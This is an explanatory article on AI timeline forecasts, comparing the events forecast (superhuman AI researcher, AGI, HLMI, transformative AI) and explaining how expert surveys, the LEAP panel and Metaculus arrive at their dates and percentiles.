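# Forecasts of transformative AI between 2030 and 2100, and what "imminent" means in them

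## What does an AI timeline forecast state?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, professional forecasters and people who build mathematical models of AI progress publish such estimates, with dates ranging from next year to the next century. A complete forecast specifies an event, a probability for each year in which the event could happen, and the conditions under which those probabilities hold. In conversation, people usually give only one number, as in "I have a two-year timeline".

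Two published forecasts show how much a single number can leave out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November 2026, forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. The researchers surveyed in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave even odds that machines would be able to do every human occupation by 2116. The forecasts came from different people and were made three years apart, during which AI progressed. They also predict different events, and automating one profession is a much smaller change than automating all of them.

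### The events that people forecast

The narrowest milestone discussed here requires skill only in AI research, not in other work such as practising law or wiring a house. Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call it the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Roughly, a company would prefer this AI working alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Forecasters watch for it because it could speed up the development of its own successors.

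AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The term comes from *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, whose author later judged that SAR is probably less demanding than TED-AI. An AI could do excellent research even if its vision were worse than a person's, but TED-AI must not have such a weakness.

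Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a similar but looser term for AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's definition, which Ajeya Cotra quotes in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet one of these definitions but not the other. People already disagree about whether AGI exists. Cotra argued in early 2026 that it did not, and added that she tries to avoid the word. The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped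 it as well. The philosopher Toby Ord is more accepting of the term's vagueness. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below even though none of them could say at which step they entered it.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also includes physical work. Grace and colleagues told their respondents that it arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks such as jury service where being human matters in itself. Other surveys have used the same initials for easier events. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used them for "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could carry out every occupation, rather than every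 task, better and more cheaply than people. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed put even odds on HLMI by 2047, some seventy years before their date for full automation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap is so large, when the two events would be expected to fall close together because occupations consist largely of tasks.

Reaching a harder milestone generally means having reached the easier ones. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people also do AI research that way, so a consistent forecaster cannot give HLMI a higher chance of arriving by 2040 than SAR. The November 2026 forecasts fit this order. The forecasters all thought SAR likely to arrive in 2027, while their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

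Transformative AI (TAI) is the widest category, and consequences define it rather than a list of skills. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. His more detailed version offers several routes, any of which is enough:

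- AI able to do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change;
- AI able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of the change.

TAI could therefore come before AGI or HLMI. An AI that read the scientific literature, produced hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while lacking many ordinary human abilities. But to count as TAI, it would need to have a much larger effect than everyday use of "transformative" suggests. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that consultants were already describing AI as transforming business, and that such effects fell far short of an industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What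 Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it.

### Capability and effect

Some of these events are advances in what AI can do, and others are changes in the economy. Grace and colleagues instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive in a year when nearly everyone still had a job. A forecast that world output will grow by 15% in a single year also depends on firms buying the systems, building the power stations and rearranging the work. Karnofsky's short definition of TAI requires that the change come about, while the first two routes in his long definition require only that AI be capable of certain work. He says that neither definition strictly implies the other.

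Forecasters disagree about how long deployment would lag behind capability. Cotra proposes a milestone that includes deployment, a "self-sufficient" AI population, meaning AI systems that, with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, could keep copying themselves if every human died. The milestone would not have arrived if AI were capable of running all of that but people still did the physical maintenance. She expects the delay to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers have strong reasons to automate themselves, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption inside that industry by more than a couple of years. Her argument covers only that industry, which is unusually eager to automate, so someone who accepts it could still expect hospitals or builders to take decades.

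### From a belief to a single number

Once the event is defined, the forecast is an arrival distribution, which gives a probability for each year the event could arrive and a probability that it never does. Adding up the probabilities from now to a given year gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by then. A percentile is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level, so the 10th percentile is the year by which it reaches 10%.

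The following distribution is invented and uses round numbers. It describes one forecaster's belief about when AGI will arrive. She spreads the probability in each row evenly over that row's years.

| Years from now | Probability of arrival in this span | Cumulative probability at its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 35% |
| 6 to 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 9 to 20 | 10% | 60% |
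| 21 to 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Never | 20% | – |

She could truthfully give three different answers when asked for her timeline. "Three years" is her 10th percentile. "Five years" is her mode, the most probable single year for AGI to arrive, although she thinks it more likely than not that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. "Eight years" is her median, the point at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

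The mean, or probability-weighted average, is harder to give. To calculate it she would multiply each waiting time by its probability and add up the results. "Never" has no waiting time to multiply, and if she treats it as an infinite wait, 20% of infinity is still infinite. The same happens if "never" has a probability of only 1%. What she can calculate is the mean conditional on arrival, which leaves "never" out and rescales the rest. Taking the middle of each row, the sum is

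0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.10 × 14.5 + 0.20 × 60.5 = 15.95,

and dividing by the 80% chance that AGI arrives at all gives just under 20 years. So "AI in twenty years" reports the same belief as "AI in three". About three quarters of the sum comes from the row for years 21 to 100, which is why a few remote possibilities pull the mean so far beyond the median. She also has no 90th percentile, since her cumulative probability never gets past 80%.

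Surveys and forecasting sites mostly report medians, but a reader cannot assume that every forecast date is one. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a year in its title. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the group had tried to present what it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. Some months earlier, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) had defined both terms, along with a third possibility, the date a model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulations.

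Real distributions have much the same lopsided shape as the invented one. Ord describes the one that Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, held for TED-AI in early 2026. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, four years away, and the 10th to 90th percentiles ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier, but the distribution shows how little a listener would have learned from "2030" alone. Ord thinks most listeners would take "four years" to mean something like three to five.

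### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

A wide range of dates can mean that each forecaster is unsure, or that confident forecasters disagree with one another. Suppose everyone on a panel of 100 people gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. On a second panel, 50 people are certain it will arrive by then and 50 are certain it will not. The average probability is 50% on both panels, even though everyone on the first agrees and half of the second is badly wrong.

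Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separated uncertainty within a forecast from disagreement between experts, using the answers that Grace and colleagues had collected. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and found that the median expert was uncertain over a wide range of dates, putting the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The experts also disagreed about 2048 itself, with the middle half giving chances from 1% to 60%. On the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed one cluster near zero and another near certainty, much like the second panel. Adamczewski points out that some of this spread may not be settled disagreement, because the answers shifted so much with the wording of the question.

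A survey's overall forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to become 10% likely, the median answer was 40 years, but a handful of enormous answers raised the mean to about 508,000. Analysts therefore tend to average probabilities at a given year, or to take medians. The narrow "confidence interval" around a survey's average curve shows how precisely the survey has measured the average, not how far the experts agree. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because Grace and colleagues had more respondents, not because opinions had converged.

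Individual forecasters' distributions can also overlap when their medians are far apart. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed so much that, listed alone, they would seem to contradict each other, but the distributions were so broad that all three gave real probability to many of the same years.

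### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast holds only if a stated assumption does. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it happened. The median answers were 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050", but the 50% applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and by 2065 about 60%. The year that reaches an unconditional 50% lies somewhere in between. (The figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year.)

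Other conditions concern what happens in the world in the meantime. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for a world in which progress is as fast as technically feasible, and the November 2026 forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who thinks a slowdown is possible has to adjust the forecast to include it. If the chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. This moves the median from before 2030 to after it, with no change in the forecaster's view of the technology.

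## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI?

Most of the dates given by AI researchers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, it asked people who had recently published in leading AI venues when certain milestones would become feasible, including high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour. It kept the questions almost identical so that the answers could be compared across years.

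The newest round surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024, and AI Impacts released the results in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" in the headline but gives no year for HLMI or for labour. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports from the full results that the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

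The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts has published a reanalysis of it, along with the code. The survey's answers are three years old, but they give the most detailed picture of how researchers spread their probability over the century.

### The dates, from 2012 to 2023

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, everyone they could reach who had published in the past year at five conferences or in one journal. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to only a random subset of the sample, so 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for the full automation of labour. The average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation, it was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

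| Survey | Respondents | Year HLMI reaches 50% | Year full automation of labour reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for HLMI hardly moved. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early analysis, put the expected wait at 37 years, down from 45 in 2016, so the wait had shortened by about as much time as had passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

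Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less than those for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or coding a payment website from scratch. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. But for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

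An older survey gave an earlier date than any of these. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion*, questioned 170 people in 2012 and 2013, including conference participants and some of the most cited authors in the field. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040, but a minority named very distant years, which raised the mean to 2081. This survey differed from the later ones in three ways, so the gap does not show that researchers became more sceptical between 2013 and 2016. Müller and Bostrom asked about an easier event than HLMI, and their sample included people who had come to a conference on artificial general intelligence. They also asked everyone for years rather than probabilities, which produces earlier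 dates.

### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts use these to build a full probability distribution over arrival dates in two steps.

Grace and colleagues first fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. The density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. Suppose a researcher answers 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 80. With only two numbers to adjust, no gamma curve passes through all three of her points. One that comes close gives 15%, 47% and 92% at those years, slightly different from her answers.

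In the second step, the analysts average the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' cumulative probabilities for each year. The following example uses three invented researchers, whose medians are 10, 30 and 200 years away.

| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50% | 88% | almost 100% |
| Researcher B | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| Researcher C | 3% | 10% | 29% |
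| Mean of the three | 25% | 49% | 73% |
| Median of the three | 21% | 50% | 90% |

The mean and median match at year 30 but differ at year 100, where Researcher C's forecast alone lowers the mean by 17 points. In the early years, Researcher A's forecast raises the mean. Similarly, a small, confident minority could by itself produce the most quoted early figure in the 2023 survey, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

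Adamczewski argues that both steps depend on judgement calls, and his reanalysis made some of them differently. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, and reported the median expert at each year instead of the mean. From the same survey answers, he got a 20% chance by 2048, while the published average gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Much of the drop comes from including the answers about occupations. AI Impacts itself noted in 2022 that leaving them out biased its HLMI forecast.

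The choice of curve also affects the latest part of the forecast. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents for probabilities, the last year they offered was usually 50 years ahead, about 2073. For those respondents, the part of the labour curve that reaches 2116 is extrapolated from the curves fitted to their answers, none of which covered the 22nd century. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so if a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every job, the fitting treats that 30% as the chance of a very late arrival.

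### Tasks against occupations

A forecast that full automation will come about 70 years after HLMI is hard to defend, since occupations consist largely of tasks. AI Impacts asked only some of the participants about HLMI, so few if any individuals had to compare the two dates and notice the conflict.

Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that may have contributed to the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents who worried about war or economic collapse had reason to give a later date for labour. The labour question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard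 case in mind when they were asked about full automation.

It is unclear which order of questions gives the better forecast. Thinking about particular jobs may correct a hasty answer about "every task", or it may lead people to give too much weight to one occupation that is hard to automate. Another result from Grace and colleagues favours the earlier date. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for labour. But progress within a research area is easier to imagine than the automation of plumbing, and the respondents had spent their careers in the areas they were judging.

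The question about labour told respondents to disregard the time firms would take to adopt the machines, so 2116 is not a forecast of when people will stop working. Some readers still explain the gap by assuming that the labour date includes adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, which would help to explain the late dates.

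Neither date is a forecast of TAI. A machine that meets the HLMI definition could also do the tasks in most full-time jobs, which is one of Karnofsky's routes to TAI, so a consistent respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 would give that route at least the same chance. Grace and colleagues asked separately how likely a dramatic increase in the rate of global technological advancement was after HLMI arrived. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, so the typical researcher expected HLMI to come well before this acceleration. These medians were the same in 2016 and 2022.

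The survey's 2047 date should not appear alone as the year researchers expect human-level AI, because a writer could cite 2116 from the same paper just as accurately.

### Asking for a year against asking for a probability

The second wording effect occurs even when the event is the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A consistent forecaster's answers would fit the same probability curve either way.

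Respondents asked to name years put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it in 2057, 34 years away. The questions were assigned at random, so the gap cannot come from differences in who answered. The effect ran in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that asking in what year the chance will be 90% implies that there is such a year, while someone asked about the next 20 years can just give a low number. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups and depends partly on the decision to weight them equally.

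The two wordings produced forecasts 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved after ChatGPT. The forecast date is therefore much less certain than a single year suggests, and a difference of five or ten years between this survey and one worded differently may mean nothing. The change between surveys is more reliable, because AI Impacts asked both samples the same questions in the same proportions. Even the 2023 group with the later forecast expected HLMI sooner (34 years) than the combined 2022 sample did (37 years). Among respondents who named years, the change was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

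### Who answered, and who did not

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If researchers who expect dramatic changes from AI were more willing to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about it, the results overstate how much change the field expects. Grace responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Her first reply is that a 15% response rate is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and suggested a rate near 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later survey of AI researchers, which recruited in much the same way, got 4%. Her second reply is that people knew little about the questions when they decided to take part, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, to give uninterested people a reason to answer.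 Few people left once they saw the questions, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Of the people who saw the most skipped of the ordinary questions, on how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, 90% answered it.

Grace grants that AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to respond. She thinks they were too few to matter much, since only about 10% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. She also found that respondents who had hardly thought about that subject gave the same median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else.

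These replies are persuasive about the extinction figure, which most critics had attacked. They provide less evidence about dates, since two groups could agree on how dangerous AI is and still expect it decades apart. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI earlier. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date, contrary to the usual suspicion.

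Even if every researcher had responded, the forecasts might be unreliable. Researchers know how AI works, but few have practised putting probabilities on events decades away, and they get no feedback in their job on whether they are good at it. Grace lists the inconsistency of the answers first among the survey's weaknesses. She adds that the experts disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, even if their average turns out to be accurate. She would use the numbers as rough estimates, and thinks they are worth collecting because governments and companies already act on guesses about AI, usually without writing them down.

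### What researchers have said since

Opinion has moved since 2023, although the later evidence mostly does not give dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics, and eventually at developing AI, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when it would happen and what would follow.

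An academic who attended a safety event in October 2026 gives a more personal impression in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). University researchers had long avoided speculation because earlier generations had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. Now, the author writes, it is very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI will not manage "anytime soon". Some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task "soon enough", yet carry on living as before. This is one person's account, and "soon enough" could mean three years to one colleague and thirty to another, but the description would have fit poorly the researchers who in 2023 put full automation in the next century.

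*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison only suggests a rise. Support for a slowdown also does not show when researchers expect HLMI. A researcher might want one because they think HLMI is two years away, or because they think it is twenty years away and the safety work will take that long. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey of over 4,000 researchers, more than any AI Impacts survey reached. However, it covers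 what worried them most about AI, and the team says that the value of the answers did not lie in "their predictive power".

The most dramatic recent forecasts that name a year come from staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of them expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff work closely with the newest systems, but they also chose to work there, often because they already expected AI to matter a great deal, so their answers do not represent the field as a whole. HLMI is also a broader standard than making a scientific discovery or doing most of an office job, because it includes every physical task.

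### The probability in each period

The published dates allow an approximate answer to how researchers divided their probability over the century. For both questions, the 10% and 50% years lie almost exactly on the simplest kind of gamma curve, on which the chance that the milestone is still to come halves at regular intervals. The interval is 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour. The chance of HLMI within t years of the 2023 survey is then 1 − 2^(−t/24), and the labour curve has 93 in place of 24. Reading off the other years gives these shares:

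| Average forecast, October 2023 | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 16% | 37% | 36% | 11% |
| Full automation of labour | 5% | 13% | 25% | 57% |

The HLMI figures up to 2050 are fairly secure because they lie close to the two published points. The HLMI figure in the last column is probably too low. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree produces a longer tail than a single smooth curve, as Researcher C showed in the invented example, and the survey's method cannot separate "after 2100" from "never". Adamczewski's median expert falls between the two rows, with a little over 20% by 2050, nearly 60% in the second half of the century and about 20% after that.

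In both rows, most of the probability before 2100 falls after 2030. The period from 2030 to 2100 accounts for about 73% of the total probability for HLMI and 38% for labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asked in 2026 about AGI that needs few physical skills, also put more of its probability after 2030 than before.

These shares describe what researchers believed in October 2023. Suppose someone held the HLMI forecast then and has since learned only that HLMI has not arrived. If the probability that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 24 years, the median is always 24 years away, so her median would have moved from 2047 to late 2050. Real researchers have also seen three years of AI progress, which pushes their forecasts earlier, and a single eventful year once moved their average forecast by 13 years.

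## What do expert panels, superforecasters and forecasting sites expect?

Three groups have given dates for AGI more recently than the researchers surveyed in 2023, and their median years range from 2030 to the late 2050s. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of experts and skilled forecasters every month. The website Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who wants to make one. The organisers of a February 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders polled the attendees.

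### The LEAP panel

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute looked for people with high standing in their fields. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, mostly at top-20 institutions, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 60 members are superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. About 1,400 members of the US public also take part, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population.

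The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts in the first three waves. The institute compared them in pairs on every question where one answer clearly meant faster progress than another. Only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more doubtful about AI, nor industry staff more confident in it, despite their reputations. Anthropic's staff gave much bolder forecasts, but that does not conflict with this result, because only about a quarter of LEAP's industry members work for one of the five leading companies.

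### From "if it happens" to a date

LEAP's dates for AGI come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. That wave used the institute's strict definition of AGI, based on outperforming 90th-percentile professionals at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The chances for each year are conditional on that agreement, so multiplying them by 80% gives the overall chances.

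| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 0.8 × 100% = 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50% ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the overall median falls near 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result omits the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is about seven years earlier than the experts' overall median.

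The table also shows that the typical expert gives a 20% chance to each of five periods: up to 2039, 2039 to 2050, 2050 to 2065, 2065 to 2100, and after 2100 or never. The earlier periods are shorter, so they have more probability per year.

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, or about a 40% chance by 2047. If their probabilities have a similar shape to the experts', their overall median is in the mid-2050s. When LEAP began, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress than experts. By the eighth wave, they expected some milestones sooner than experts did. For example, they thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030.

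Multiplying two medians only approximates the panel's median forecast. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. Ben answers 80% and 75%, and Chloe answers 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three people's overall chances for 2050 are 27%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 27%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead. Multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median would avoid the error.

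The announcement also contains two definitions of AGI. A footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is harder than beating the 90th percentile, as the longer definition requires, but the footnote sets no cost limit. Panelists presumably used the longer definition, because it appears beside the results.

### Forecasting the panel's opinion

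The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the chance that it will exist. The institute asks about agreement because it wants to score forecasts, and it can count votes even if people never agree on a definition of AGI. But a panel may recognise AGI several years late or declare it too soon. A forecast for 2080 also depends on the judgement of panelists who may not have been born yet.

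A question in the first wave, in summer 2025, had caused a dispute over the same device. The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these predicted shares as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

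Readers objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think her almost certain to win. Similarly, a panelist might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% if it does not. Her best answer would be the average share she expects, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, because the institute scored this question by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average. Under a rule that scored the plain distance from the result, her best answer would have been 20%, which also differs from the 23% that readers want to know.

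The institute defended asking about votes because people in 2030 might disagree about which scenario had come true. It also thought it useful to separate a stubborn panelist's own view from what that panelist expects colleagues to conclude. But it accepted that it had misreported the answers. The corrected text of *Introducing LEAP* describes the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't establish what each panelist meant by their answer, and one superforecaster who took part said he had misread the question. The 23% is therefore weak evidence about how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

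Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand, while other people told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. People interpreted the same description so differently that a vote on whether AGI exists could also stay divided for years.

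The 2026 AGI question is better worded because panelists gave the probability of a yes-or-no event, that a majority would agree. Their answers still combine a forecast of the technology with a forecast of how the panel will judge it.

### How large an effect, and how soon

LEAP's closest question to a forecast of transformative AI uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts in the eighth wave gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together give a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, which is roughly Karnofsky's definition of TAI. The superforecasters' total for those two levels is about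 32%.

This is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, for several possible reasons. The 35% is an average, which a confident minority can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. *Introducing LEAP* also gives the printing press as an example of level 9, a lower standard than the Industrial Revolution. The experts may also think that AI could transform society before it outperforms professionals in every occupation.

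Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered this question in both waves, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

In the next two waves, panelists forecast what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, but gave no new AGI date. In the rapid scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises it, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from a survey that closed in July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050 if that scenario came true, compared with about 2% over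 the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. So a typical panelist could become convinced that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 and still expect growth twenty years later to be only two or three times the recent rate. People who expect human-level AI to multiply economic growth tenfold will find this far too cautious.

### Metaculus

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community forecast and scores each user for accuracy. Since August 2020 it has asked *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* To count, a single unified system must meet four criteria. Among other things, it must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges can send text, images and audio and are told to ask difficult questions. It must also answer questions competently across many fields and have general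 robotic abilities.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of expert forecasts, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours criticises this definition mainly for being both too strict and too loose. Robotics has lagged behind other parts of AI, so a system could do most remote office jobs and still fail for lack of dexterity. The criteria also omit long projects and original scientific ideas, so another system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

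The community forecast has moved a long way, both earlier and later. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. The later medians come from saved copies of the question, including two from early 2026 that the Longterm Wiki kept.

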